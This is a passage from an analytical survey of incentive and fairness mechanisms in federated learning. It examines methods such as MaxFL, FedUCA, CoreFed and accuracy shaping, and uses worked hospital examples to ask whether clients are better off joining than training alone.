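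Alkarmi and colleagues conclude that the externality mechanism correctly identifies clients that nobody should encourage to join. This is right for a client that damages the others' models and gains nothing from their data, since it would do just as well training alone, but other clients can do some harm and still be worth including.

Suppose three similar hospitals fully value one another's data and pay 0.0366 per 1,000 records. A fourth hospital pays 0.03. It finds their records a fifth as useful as its own, and its records have a weight of −0.1 in their models. With β = 1, the externality mechanism gives these results:

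| | Fourth hospital joins | Fourth hospital stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Its utility | 0.670 | 0.684 |
| Utility of each other hospital | 0.810 | 0.791 |
| Total | 3.100 | 3.057 |

The fourth hospital does harm on balance, and it leaves, as the theorem predicts. Its departure leaves all the other hospitals worse off, because the 0.069 it was paying towards the cost of their data more than made up for the harm. They could keep it by offering an upfront payment of just over 0.014, and everyone would be better off than if it had left. A negative IR gap is therefore not enough to show that a client should leave. The federation would have to compare total welfare with and without that client.

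The federation might also avoid the harm without losing the client. In this model, every record a client contributes affects all the other clients by a fixed amount, but a personalised method such as SP-CACW could give the fourth hospital's data no weight in the other hospitals' models while still letting that hospital learn from their data. This matters most when a hospital's data is harmful only because its patients are unusual, since excluding the hospital would do nothing to improve care for those patients.

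## Can a server keep clients in without paying them?

Some federations will not want to set prices or move money between members. The server can still influence whether clients stay, because it decides how much weight each client's update gets and which clients train together.

### Counting satisfied clients

*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) proposes MaxFL, a method that tries to satisfy as many clients as possible. Each client k sets a threshold ρₖ, such as the loss of a model it has trained alone. The shared model w appeals to client k if w's loss on that client's data is below ρₖ. Global model appeal is the share of clients that the model appeals to.

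The server cannot maximise this share through small improvements to the model, because the share changes only when a client crosses its threshold. MaxFL therefore replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It minimises the average of σ(Fₖ(w) − ρₖ) over clients, where Fₖ(w) is client k's training loss and ρₖ is its threshold. The sigmoid is close to 0 for a client whose loss is far below its threshold and close to 1 for a client whose loss is far above it.

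By the chain rule, the gradient of client k's term is its ordinary gradient multiplied by

qₖ = σ(xₖ) × (1 − σ(xₖ))

This is the weight on client k's update. It is 0.25 when the loss is at the threshold, 0.105 when the loss is 2 above or below it, and less than 0.007 when the loss is 5 above or below. A small change in the model can win or lose a client near its threshold. It will not win a client whose loss is far above the threshold or lose one whose loss is far below, so clients far from their thresholds have little effect on the objective.

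A client with unusual data may have almost no influence on the shared model because the model performs so badly on its data. That makes sense if the aim is to satisfy as many clients as possible, but individual rationality requires that no client do worse than it would by training alone.

Cho and colleagues tested MaxFL on images of clothing, divided among 100 clients, and on handwritten characters, divided among 500. Training lasted 200 rounds. After the first 10, clients could leave or return depending on whether the shared model met their thresholds.

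| Method | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: clients satisfied | Characters: accuracy | Characters: clients satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 43.7% | 4% | 35.2% | 2% |
| FedProx | 44.6% | 5% | 34.1% | 0.4% |
| Per-FedAvg (personalised) | 46.6% | 5% | 34.8% | 0.3% |
| q-FFL (favours clients with high losses) | 29.9% | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| MaxFL | 70.9% | 37% | 57.3% | 25% |

MaxFL satisfied far more clients than the other methods, and its model was more accurate because more clients stayed to train it. But 63% of clients on one task and 75% on the other still got a model that did not meet their thresholds.

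The thresholds came from only 100 local training steps, so a hospital that had fully trained its own model might well set a stricter one. Cho and colleagues also measured the local model's loss on its training records. With enough training, that loss approaches the lowest that any model of the same design could reach on those records. No shared model could then beat the threshold, even if it was much better on new patients. Clients should therefore use held-out records to set their thresholds.

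In another test, new clients could use either the shared model or their own. On the clothing images, the shared model met the thresholds of 55% of new clients with MaxFL and 8% with federated averaging. But the clients' average accuracy with their preferred model was almost the same, at 98.8% with MaxFL and 98.5% with federated averaging. The local models must already have been nearly perfect, probably because each client had images from only a few classes. MaxFL gave the server many more willing participants, but the typical client gained very little accuracy in return for the effort of taking part.

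### Asking clients what they need

In FedUCA, a method by Yashwanth and colleagues, clients report in each round how their accuracy depends on their own weight in the average, so the server doesn't have to infer each client's needs from its loss.

1. The server sends each client the shared model and the weight that the client's last update had in it.
2. The client subtracts its own contribution, which leaves a model of the rest of the federation. It also trains a new local model.
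3. It mixes the two models in different proportions and tests the mixtures on held-out records. This gives a curve of accuracy against the client's own weight, which the client summarises with a quadratic formula.
4. The client reports the curve and the lowest accuracy it will accept. It sends its model update only if the curve, at its current weight, is above that minimum.
5. The server searches for weights that meet every client's threshold. If it cannot meet them all, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls.
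6. It averages the updates using the new weights. For a client that has declined, it reuses the last update it received.

The curve usually peaks somewhere between no weight and all the weight.

Minimising the sum of squared shortfalls can leave more clients dissatisfied than necessary. Given a choice between leaving two clients 2 points short each and leaving one client 3 points short, the server would leave the two short, because their squared shortfalls sum to 8 rather than 9, and would lose two clients instead of one.

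If no client's threshold can be met, the server picks a client at random and gives that client a weight that satisfies it, so at least one client takes part in the next round.

The main experiments ran for 100 rounds. The table shows results for ten clients with skewed data, including the average share of clients that took part in each round. MaxFL appears in the paper under an earlier name, IncFL.

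| Method | CIFAR-10: participation | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Clothing: participation | Clothing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 11% | 16.6% | 5% | 53.3% |
| MaxFL | 10% | 32.4% | 35% | 37.1% |
| FedUCA | 53% | 66.9% | 53% | 83.2% |

On a text-classification task, FedUCA kept 66% of clients and reached 48% accuracy, while the other methods kept at most 8% and reached at most 23%. According to Yashwanth and colleagues, the other methods fail because averaging very different local models gives a poor shared model, which most clients reject. The server then has fewer new updates to work with, so the next shared model is even worse.

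These participation rates do not show how many clients would be better off training alone. A client that accepts the shared model trains its next local model from it, so the local model also benefits from the federation. For example, only 8% of clients took part on CIFAR-10 with Ditto, because clients with good personalised models rejected the shared one. Those clients might still have had good reason to stay, since the federation had helped to produce their personalised models.

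The clients in FedUCA also faced an easier test. They used their fitted curves, which describe a mixture that includes their newly trained local model, while clients using the other methods tested the shared model itself. When FedUCA's clients also tested the shared model, participation fell from 53% to 40% and accuracy from about 66% to 58%, which is still far better than federated averaging.

Federated averaging was a stronger competitor when clients had to take part in the first five rounds, which raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.6% to 47.7%. When Yashwanth and colleagues applied the same type of threshold to all methods, this version kept 43% of clients with 47% accuracy, and FedUCA kept 44% with 48% accuracy. But with less skewed training data, FedUCA kept 33% of clients and this version kept only 5%.

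### Does randomising the weights help?

FedUCA's server computes several plans, usually five, that each assign every client a weight, and it draws a random probability for each plan. Each client's average accuracy across the plans must meet that client's threshold. The server then combines the updates using each client's average weight, rather than carrying out any individual plan.

Suppose one of five clients gets a weight of 0 under one plan and 0.4 under another, and the two plans are equally likely. According to its curve, its accuracy would be 60% under the first plan and 75% under the second, an average of 67.5%. If its threshold is 67.5%, the plans only just satisfy it. But the server uses the average weight of 0.2, at which the curve gives 69.5%, 2 points above the client's threshold.

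This surplus follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that a concave curve is at least as high at the average of several points as the average of its heights at those points. So if random plans can meet a group of thresholds, the server could meet the same thresholds by choosing the average weights directly. This contradicts Yashwanth and colleagues' argument that the surplus can satisfy clients when no single set of weights could, because the average weights are a single set of weights.

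Randomising provides a safety margin, because the server's test is harder to pass than the client's. A margin is useful when the curves are only estimates, but adding 2 points to each threshold is a simpler way to get one. FedUCA already has a setting for this.

In the ablations, using one plan instead of five reduced participation from 53% to 29% on CIFAR-10 and from 54% to 37% on CIFAR-100. These results do not isolate the effect of randomising, because the single-plan version also drops the rule that each client's weights must average 1/N across the plans, where N is the number of clients. That rule keeps the weights fairly close to equal.

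Another experiment helps separate the two effects. A parameter δ controls how evenly the server spreads probability across the plans. At δ = 1,000, the plans are almost equally likely, so the rule keeps every client's average weight very close to 1/N. Participation was still about 49%, compared with a peak of about 54% at δ = 1 and 35% at δ = 0.01. Nearly equal weights therefore accounted for most of the peak participation, and the varied plans added perhaps 5 percentage points.

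Federated averaging also used equal weights in these experiments, but kept only 11% of clients. Most of FedUCA's advantage over it probably comes from other parts of the procedure, such as the easier test. Measuring what randomising adds would require comparing FedUCA with a single set of weights that stays close to equal and has a fixed safety margin.

FedUCA also assumes that clients report their thresholds truthfully. When every client raised its threshold by 5%, participation fell to 40%. At 10%, it fell to 1.3%, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. These results suggest that even honest clients may be hard to satisfy, because the thresholds in the main experiments leave out the costs of taking part. A hospital that needs a 10% improvement to cover those costs would report the same threshold as one that exaggerates by 10%.

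### Clients that leave once they are satisfied

A client may also leave because the shared model is already good enough. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, give the example of a government agency that recruits several dozen hospitals to build a model of the long-term effects of COVID-19. Each round takes a hospital time and computing, so the hospital can keep a copy of the model and stop contributing once it works well on the hospital's own patients.

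The hospital loses nothing by leaving, but the agency's model may no longer work for that hospital's type of patient. In one test on CIFAR-10, the shared model's average accuracy peaked at about 46% before any client left and had fallen to around 22% after 500 iterations. Han and colleagues point out that MaxFL does not prevent this, because some clients can reach their thresholds long before others.

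Han and colleagues' method, ADA-GD, adjusts the direction of each update. When a client is close to its target, the server uses that client's gradient to remove the part of the other clients' combined update that would push the client past its target. The model can still improve for the others. Han and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model approaches one that satisfies every client without any of them leaving early.

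The proof requires convex losses and a single model that suits all clients, so it does not cover the conflicts between clients that MaxFL and FedUCA are designed to manage. Holding a hospital just short of its target also makes it take part in more rounds. Han and colleagues assume that the cost of each round to a client is very small compared with the value of a satisfactory model.

### What a single shared model can guarantee

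Suppose three hospitals need such different models that any improvement for one comes at the others' expense. Each would get a utility of 1 from its ideal model, but their utilities from any shared model sum to 1, so at least one hospital gets a third or less. If each can build its ideal model alone, no set of weights makes joining individually rational for all three.

In *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) use an example of this kind to show that their guarantee cannot be made stronger in general. They adapt core stability, which rules out any group of clients that would all do better by leaving together. In their version, a group S of the n clients has a valid objection only if another model would give every member at least n/|S| times its current utility, and at least one member more than that. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine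 Learning* (2024) notes that this is weaker than the usual definition.

Core stability guarantees a single client only 1/n of its best possible utility, where n is the number of clients. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues define utility as a constant M minus the loss. With three clients and M = 3, a client that could achieve a loss of 0.3 alone would have a utility of 2.7. The guarantee gives it at least 0.9, which allows a loss of up to 2.1. A client could therefore be much worse off in a core-stable federation than training alone.

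Their training method, CoreFed, maximises the product of the clients' utilities. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, so each client's gradient gets a weight of 1/uᵢ, where uᵢ is its utility. If the losses are convex, then for any alternative model θ′, the best model θ* satisfies

Σᵢ uᵢ(θ′)/uᵢ(θ*) ≤ n

The guarantee follows because, if a group S had a valid objection, its members' ratios alone would sum to more than |S| × n/|S| = n, which is impossible. For neural networks, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove only an approximate version that compares the model with others close to it.

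Unlike MaxFL, CoreFed gives more weight to badly served clients. In one image-classification test with three clients, federated averaging gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46. At those utilities, CoreFed would give the first client about 14 times as much weight as the third, while MaxFL might give the first almost none if it was far from its threshold. CoreFed raised the first client's utility to 1.63, while the other two fell slightly to 3.17 and 3.32. The main tests compare CoreFed only with federated averaging, so they do not show whether any client would have done better training alone.

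### Letting clients choose their partners

If one model cannot satisfy everyone, the server can divide the clients into groups. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* looks for a division that no set of clients would want to change. It starts by finding the partners that each client needs to reach its best result. In its example with six clients:

- Client 1 needs client 2, client 2 needs client 3, and client 3 needs client 1.
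- Clients 5 and 6 need each other.
- Client 4 would like to train with clients 2 and 5, but neither of them needs it.

Clients 1, 2 and 3 form a group that needs all three members, because if client 1 left, client 3 would have no reason to stay, and then neither would client 2. Clients 5 and 6 form another group. Client 4 trains alone because it has nothing to offer the clients it wants as partners.

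With more clients, an algorithm draws an arrow to each client from every partner it needs. It looks for sets of clients in which a path of arrows leads from any member to any other. If every member can reach its best result within the set, the set becomes a group. The algorithm removes that group, recalculates the remaining clients' needs and repeats. The paper proves that each pass finds at least one group and that the final division is an equilibrium. Every client does at least as well as it would alone, provided the server has measured the benefits correctly.

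The paper tested this on data from ten real hospitals, predicting which intensive-care patients would die. Five hospitals had about 1,000 records each and five had about 100. Under federated averaging, two hospitals ranked patients by risk less accurately than they did with local models, one of them by 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the equilibrium, no hospital did worse than it did training alone, and eight did better. The average score was 70.1 in the equilibrium, compared with 66.4 for local training and 69.6 for federated averaging. The smaller hospitals' scores are unreliable because more than 90% of the records were of patients who survived, which left very few deaths for testing.

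When each hospital could learn from any of the others, whether or not it helped them in return, the average was 75.9. Requiring mutual benefit lowered the average by almost 6 points. One small clinic scored 83 with unrestricted access to the others' data but only 70 in the equilibrium, where no hospital needed it as a partner.

The result was even more lopsided in a test with income data, where one client had about 500 records of people with doctorates and the other had more than 30,000 records of everyone else. Collaboration raised the small client's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.0%, but the large client did best alone, so in equilibrium they did not collaborate. The small client might gladly have paid for those 10 points, and a fairly small payment could have persuaded the large one to collaborate.

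One client's refusal can also lead others to leave. If each client's data includes all the data of every smaller client, the largest has no reason to stay. Once it leaves, the second-largest has nothing to learn from the rest, so it leaves too, and so on until every client trains alone.

The server first has to train models on everyone's data to find out who benefits from whom. The paper suggests that a trusted third party, such as an industry association, could do this. Every hospital would have to take part before knowing whether it would end up in a group.

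A stable division may also not exist. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, calls a division Nash-stable if no client would gain by moving to another group or going alone. Like the kinds of stability that Donahue and Kleinberg use, this implies individual rationality. But when the members of each group split its surplus equally, three of five test runs on CIFAR-10 had no Nash-stable division.

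Hasan solves this with payments that give both members of any pair the same benefit from being together. When a client moves to a group it prefers, its gain equals the increase in the sum of these pair values across all groups. Every move therefore raises the sum, and since there are finitely many ways to group the clients, the moves eventually stop. Without payments, the argument would work only if clients naturally helped each other equally, and the two clients in the income test clearly did not.

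### When too few clients join at the start

A federation that would benefit its members may never start, because each client waits for others to join. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) analyses this as a network effect, just as a telephone is more useful when more people have one.

In their main example, each client has n records and wants to estimate the average of the whole population from which the clients come. A client's own average may differ from the population's, and σ² is the variance of those differences. If individual records have a variance of 1, joining a federation of K clients reduces the expected squared error by

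((K − 1)/K) × (σ² + 1/n)

(The published formula has a different σ² term, apparently because of an algebra error, but the gain rises with K either way.) A client joins if it expects this gain to at least equal its cost. Clients then see how many have joined and reconsider.

Suppose ten hospitals each value the gain at 12 × (K − 1)/K. Joining costs eight of them 7 each and the other two 11 each.

| Members | Gain to each | Hospitals willing to join at that gain |
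|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 8 |

The federation has a tipping point between two and three members. If the hospitals expect only two members, nobody joins, but if they expect three, eight join and each ends up 3.5 better off than alone. Both outcomes are stable, since a hospital has no reason to join an empty federation and none of the eight members has a reason to leave. The two hospitals with high costs stay out in either case.

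Hu and colleagues propose paying the clients with the lowest costs until the federation passes the tipping point. Here, covering three hospitals' costs would take 21, compared with 56 for all eight. A server without money could ask each hospital to promise to join if at least two others do, so that no hospital would risk paying 7 for a gain of 6.

Compulsory early rounds can have a similar effect. In the experiments by Yashwanth and colleagues, the five compulsory rounds nearly tripled the accuracy of federated averaging on CIFAR-10. MaxFL's clients also had to be available for the first ten rounds. But a server can only make early rounds compulsory if clients have already agreed to take part.

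Hu and colleagues assume that more data always makes joining more attractive. This is reasonable in their example, because all the clients want to estimate the same average. If each client wants to estimate its own average, as in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, extra members can make the shared model worse for some clients and cause them to leave.

An established federation can also collapse if participation falls below a tipping point. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this a domino exit. It treats the share of clients taking part in one round as a function of the share in the round before, and shows that domino exits are impossible if only one level of participation can sustain itself. This is true, for example, if a drop in participation always causes a drop at most half as large in the next round. The single self-sustaining level might still be low. The server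 would also find it hard to estimate how strongly clients react to one another's departures, because it sees only part of what drives their decisions.

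## Does the guarantee survive clients who contribute too little or lie?

A client's gain from joining depends on what the others do afterwards. A hospital may join because it expects its partners to label a certain number of scans and report their results honestly. If they label fewer, or invent data to hide the shortfall, the hospital may be worse off than if it had trained alone.

### Giving everyone the full model

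In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan consider clients that pay a fixed cost for each record and all draw from the same distribution, so more data helps everyone and there is no negative transfer. Their individual rationality condition requires that a client contributing mᵢ records receive a model with an accuracy of at least a(mᵢ), where a(m) is the accuracy of a model trained on m records. The cost of the records cancels out because the client would pay it whether it joined or trained alone.

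A server that gives everyone the model trained on all the records always meets this condition, but clients can then free-ride. In the example of three identical hospitals from the discussion of Shapley payments, collecting 1,000 records costs 0.03, and S thousand records produce a model worth 1 − 1/(1 + S) to each hospital. Alone, each hospital would collect about 4,800 records, because further records would cost more than they add to the model's value. Once the federation has about 4,800 records in total, collecting more would also cost any member more than it gains, so nobody does.

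The client with the lowest cost may be the only one to contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the federation then has only as many records as that client would have collected alone. If the task is too expensive for any client to attempt alone, no client collects data and the federation produces no model.

Individual rationality still holds because no hospital is worse off than it would be alone, although the federation's model is no better than one hospital's local model. A hospital training alone has a utility of 0.684. If the three hospitals split the 4,800 records equally, each has a utility of 0.779. If one hospital collects them all, its utility is 0.684 and the other two each have 0.827.

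### Tying accuracy to contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which a client that contributes less receives a less accurate model. The server can lower a model's accuracy by training it on fewer records or by adding noise.

1. A client that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own records.
2. Beyond that amount, each additional record earns the client slightly more accuracy than the record costs.
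3. The reward stops rising at this rate once the client has the model trained on everyone's records.

Individual rationality limits how far the server can degrade the model in step 1. A client with mᵢ records must get an accuracy of at least a(mᵢ). Threatening it with less would not deter it any further, since it could reach a(mᵢ) by training on those records alone. At equilibrium, every client contributes enough to receive the full model, so the server never has to degrade it.

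The table compares the possible outcomes for the three hospitals.

| Arrangement | Records per hospital | Value of the model | Utility per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 4,800 | 0.827 | 0.684 |
| Full model for everyone, work split equally | 1,600 | 0.827 | 0.779 |
| Highest total utility | 3,000 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Accuracy shaping | 9,400 | 0.966 | 0.684 |

Accuracy shaping produces by far the best model, but leaves each hospital with the same utility as training alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens, because the scheme is designed to collect as much data as possible without driving anyone away. The whole benefit of collaborating goes to the model's eventual users, who get better accuracy. The hospitals would prefer the arrangement with free-riding.

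The outside option also limits how much data the server can extract. Even a perfect model is worth only 1, so a hospital that would get 0.684 alone will spend at most 0.316 on data, enough for about 10,500 records, however many hospitals join. A hospital at this limit has no margin for costs the calculation leaves out, such as legal review, though Karimireddy and colleagues say the scheme can be extended to include a fixed cost of joining.

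The server also has to know each client's costs. If it sets the reward assuming a cost of 0.03 but a hospital's true cost is 0.033, additional records earn the hospital less than they cost, so the hospital will contribute no more than it would have collected alone and get back only its own model. When costs are private, the server can design the rewards so that clients report them truthfully, but it has to leave the clients some of the benefit. The server must also prevent clients from faking records, a problem that Karimireddy and colleagues leave open. *FACT or Fiction* proposes a scheme that penalises free-riding and tries to stop clients from lying to the server to avoid contributing.

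### Using models as rewards

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, base each client's model on its Shapley value. They measure the value of data by its information gain, which is how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. Unlike money, a model can be copied, so the rewards can add up to more than the value of the combined data. Client i receives a model worth

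rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ × v

where φᵢ is its Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value in the group, v is the value of everyone's data together, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1.

In their example, one client's data is worth 7 alone, another's is worth 5, and the two datasets together are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. With ρ = 1, the rewards are proportional to these values, so the first client gets a model worth 8 and the second gets one worth 4.8. The second client could have had 5 by training alone, so strictly proportional rewards violate individual rationality. Any ρ up to about 0.92 restores it. With ρ = 0.5, the second client gets a model worth 6.2. Lowering ρ doesn't reduce the first client's accuracy, but if the two clients compete, the first might object to the smaller gap between their models.

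To produce a model of the chosen value, the server adds noise to the other clients' data but not to the client's own. Even with unlimited noise, the model still benefits fully from the client's own data, so this method could not produce a model worth only 4.8 in the example.

The guarantee covers information gain, not accuracy. In tests on diabetes and house-price data, the clients' rewards all satisfied individual rationality, but around 15% of the time the model a client received as its reward made worse predictions on test data than the client's own model. Some of these clients had little or nothing to gain even from the full model. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) measures contributions in relative terms instead and proves that the same kinds of guarantee hold.

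### Rewarding clients during training

In ordinary federated learning, the server sends out the full shared model in every round, so degrading the final version comes too late. Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, therefore vary what clients receive throughout training. Their method, IAFL, gives each client the average of its own update and a random selection of the other clients' updates. The share of the others' updates it receives is

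(pᵢ/p_max)^(1−κ)

where pᵢ is the client's contribution, p_max is a ceiling on contributions, and κ controls how generous the server is. With κ = 0.5, a client that contributes a quarter of the maximum gets half of the other clients' updates.

Wu and colleagues show that IAFL is individually rational if a client's reward never falls when contributions increase, a condition that rules out negative transfer. They then tested 50 clients in 29 settings and measured the share whose models were at least as accurate as their local ones. IAFL had the highest share, or tied for it, in 24 settings, and its share was 100% in 17. The table shows this share for CIFAR-10. Rank is an earlier method, from *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022), that also gives better models to clients that contribute more.

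| Clients' data | Federated averaging with fine-tuning | Rank | IAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes per client | 0% | 2% | 46% |
| Uneven mix of classes | 26% | 33% | 67% |
| Unequal amounts of data | 91% | 54% | 96% |
| Similar data | 100% | 99% | 100% |

When each client had data from only three classes, more than half got lower accuracy with IAFL than by training alone, despite the guarantee. Wu and colleagues explain that the proof requires accuracy to rise steadily with contributions, but it does not. When they compared test loss instead, individual rationality held in almost every setting. A hospital that acts on the model's yes-or-no predictions would care more about accuracy than test loss.

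Free-riders received much worse models. On CIFAR-100, a client that received only 9% of the updates reached 4.6% accuracy with κ = 0 and 19.2% with κ = 0.8. But clients whose models have drifted apart send updates that fit one another's models poorly, which harms everyone. To correct this, the server sends a client a common reference model with a small probability in each round, say 1%. At that rate, a free-rider would have about a 95% chance of receiving this model at least once in 300 rounds, and could then keep a copy and leave.

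*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets clients choose how much data to use and adapts the training to their choices, instead of rewarding larger contributions. In each round, a client uses more records if doing so would leave it better off overall and fewer if it would not. The server then weights the clients by their new totals. Maleki and colleagues prove that when conditions ensure a single Nash equilibrium, the contributions approach it quickly and the model also converges.

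This equilibrium need not be individually rational, because each client must contribute a fixed minimum number of records. In one of the paper's example payoffs, a client gains 1 from each of its own records and some further benefit from the other clients' records. If each record costs it 1.5 and the minimum is 100, it loses 50 on its own data and should leave unless the others' data is worth at least 50 to it. The method also relies on clients to report their totals honestly, even though reporting a larger total gives a client more influence over the model.

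### When the cheapest client does all the work

In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025) let clients submit whatever they like, including invented data. The clients all want to estimate the same unknown averages, but they pay different amounts to collect samples. A client's penalty is its expected squared error plus its collection costs. No money changes hands.

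A client that estimates one average from n samples of its own has a penalty of

σ²/n + cn

where σ² is the variance of a sample and c is its cost. Collecting more is worthwhile until the reduction in error from one more sample equals its cost, which happens when σ²/n² = c, or n = σ/√c. Each term is then σ√c, so the lowest possible penalty alone is 2σ√c. A client that wants several averages adds up these penalties.

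Clinton and colleagues give an example with three clients, σ = 10, and costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per sample. The table shows how many samples each client collects, with its penalty in brackets.

| | Alone | Lowest total penalty | Lowest total with nobody worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (cost 0.033) | 55 (3.63) | 95 (4.20) | 71 (3.63) |
| Client 2 (cost 0.066) | 39 (5.14) | 0 (1.05) | 7 (1.73) |
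| Client 3 (cost 0.1) | 32 (6.32) | 0 (1.05) | 0 (1.28) |
| Total penalty | 15.10 | 6.29 | 6.64 |

Because all three clients benefit from every sample, the total penalty is lowest when client 1, which has the lowest collection cost, collects 95 samples and the others collect none. But its penalty is then about 4.2, compared with 3.6 alone, so it should refuse. Maximising social welfare violates individual rationality here even though the clients all want the same answer and none of them lies.

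Clinton and colleagues therefore aim for the last column, which has the lowest total penalty of any arrangement that leaves nobody worse off, though client 1 only breaks even. They show that their mechanism can also target a fairer division of the work, but the total penalty is then higher.

The arrangement in the last column fails if client 2 free-rides by collecting no data. This cuts client 2's penalty from 1.73 to 1.41 but raises client 1's to 3.75, so client 1 would then do better training alone.

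Counting the samples doesn't solve the problem, because client 2 can invent seven numbers. Suppose client 1's 71 samples average 50 and client 2 submits seven zeros. The server reports an average of 45.5 to everyone. Client 2 knows which numbers are fake, so it can remove them from the average and recover 50, while client 3 is left with 45.5.

### Checking submissions against other clients' data

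To deter this, the mechanism bases what a client receives on how well its data agrees with the other clients' data. It works as follows for a client that both collects samples and receives data from others.

1. The server draws a random set of the other clients' samples, normally as many as it asked this client to collect.
2. It compares the average of that set with the average of the client's submission, squares the difference and multiplies it by a constant.
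3. It adds noise with this variance to the rest of the other clients' data.
4. It sends the client an estimate that combines the client's submission, the comparison samples and the noisy data, with less weight on the noisy data.

With σ = 10, the expected squared difference between the averages of two honest sets of 40 samples is 5. If a client instead submits made-up numbers whose average is 10 away from the true mean, the expected squared difference is about 102, so the server adds about 20 times as much noise. Collecting only a few real samples also tends to increase the difference. Clinton and colleagues choose the constant so that a client does best by collecting exactly the recommended number of samples and submitting them unchanged, provided the others do the same. Honest clients also receive some noise, because two sets of real samples almost never have the same average.

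The check requires enough data from other clients, so the mechanism adjusts how much data it assigns clients to collect. If a client's penalty alone on some quantity is no more than four times its penalty with sharing, the server assigns it as many samples as it would collect alone and gives it none of the others' data on that quantity. In the example, this applies even to client 2, whose penalty is 5.14 alone and 1.73 with sharing. Any other client with a very small share of the work may have to do more.

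Clinton and colleagues prove that following the recommendations is a Nash equilibrium and that every client does at least as well as it would alone. With m clients, the total penalty is at most on the order of √m times the lowest total that leaves no client worse off than it would be alone. If sharing would benefit every client on each quantity considered separately, the factor is at most 8 for any number of clients. This condition always holds when there is only one quantity.

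The factor-of-8 guarantee is weak for small federations. When m identical clients work alone, their total penalty is √m times the lowest possible, so the proof guarantees an improvement only when there are more than 64 clients. Smaller federations may do much better than the bound. The mechanism also assumes that everyone knows each client's costs, and it requires the samples themselves, which hospitals in a federation normally keep private.

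### What no mechanism can guarantee

Clinton and colleagues' guarantee of individual rationality holds if the other clients follow the recommendations. A cautious hospital might want a guarantee of doing at least as well as it would alone, whatever the others do. It might also want honesty to be its best choice whatever they do, which economists call a dominant strategy. Clinton and colleagues prove that under a mechanism offering either assurance, every client's penalty is at least half what it would be alone, however many clients take part.

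Client 1 in the example shows why. If the others might send nothing useful, client 1 can be sure of matching the penalty it would have training alone only by collecting the same 55 samples it would collect alone. These cost it 1.82, half of that penalty. It must decide how many samples to collect before it sees anyone else's data, so it bears this cost even if the others turn out to be honest. The argument for dominant strategies is similar. Collecting 55 samples is client 1's best choice when the others send nothing, so no other choice can be best whatever the others do.

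This explains what Clinton and colleagues mean by saying that no "nontrivial mechanism" can offer these assurances. Leaving everyone to work alone offers both, but it is trivial because nobody gains. The theorems rule out the large gains that make big federations attractive, but not a mechanism that cuts penalties by, say, 40%. With 100 identical clients, full and honest sharing would cut each client's penalty by 90%.

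Their third impossibility result is that, for some sets of costs, every Nash equilibrium of every mechanism has a total penalty on the order of √m times the lowest total that leaves nobody worse off.

The difficulty arises when nobody can check a client's data. For example, one of 100 clients might be the only one able to measure a certain quantity, while needing the others' data on something else. The group would do best if this client collected ten times as many samples as it would for itself, and access to the others' data could make this worthwhile. But the client could collect its usual number and invent the rest, and nobody else would have data to compare them with. The total penalty for that quantity would then be about five times as high as necessary. A hospital would face this problem if it relied on the only partner that treats a rare disease.

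### Scoring data on a hidden test set

A server with its own test data has another way to check submissions. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, point out that clients can increase their information gain by submitting the same records twice. The extra copies make the model more certain without teaching it anything. They propose to score a dataset D by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to a hidden validation set T:

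v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T)

This score penalises overconfident models. Suppose a hospital has one measurement, and individual measurements have a variance of 1. A new measurement will differ from the hospital's with a variance of 2, because both vary. If the hospital submits a great many copies of its measurement, the model treats the average as known and predicts a variance of only 1. The hospital's expected score then falls by about 0.15.

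The validation set must stay secret, because a client that knew it could discard any records that did not match it. Ordinary accuracy would be a worse score, because a client can alter its data in ways that change the model but not its most likely answers.

Sim, Fan and colleagues use these scores to calculate Shapley values or similar measures, and base the rewards on those. They prove that a client maximises its expected reward by submitting its true data, provided the others are truthful. Everyone must also agree on a Bayesian model, including how each client's data relates to the model's parameters, and the validation data must fit that model. The proof does not cover ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that each client submits only one dataset, so it does not cover clients who split their data between accounts.

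### Exaggerated model updates

In federated learning, the server usually sees only model updates, which a client can falsify without changing its data. Clients have a reason to do this when their data differ, but little reason when their data are similar, since they then want the same model.

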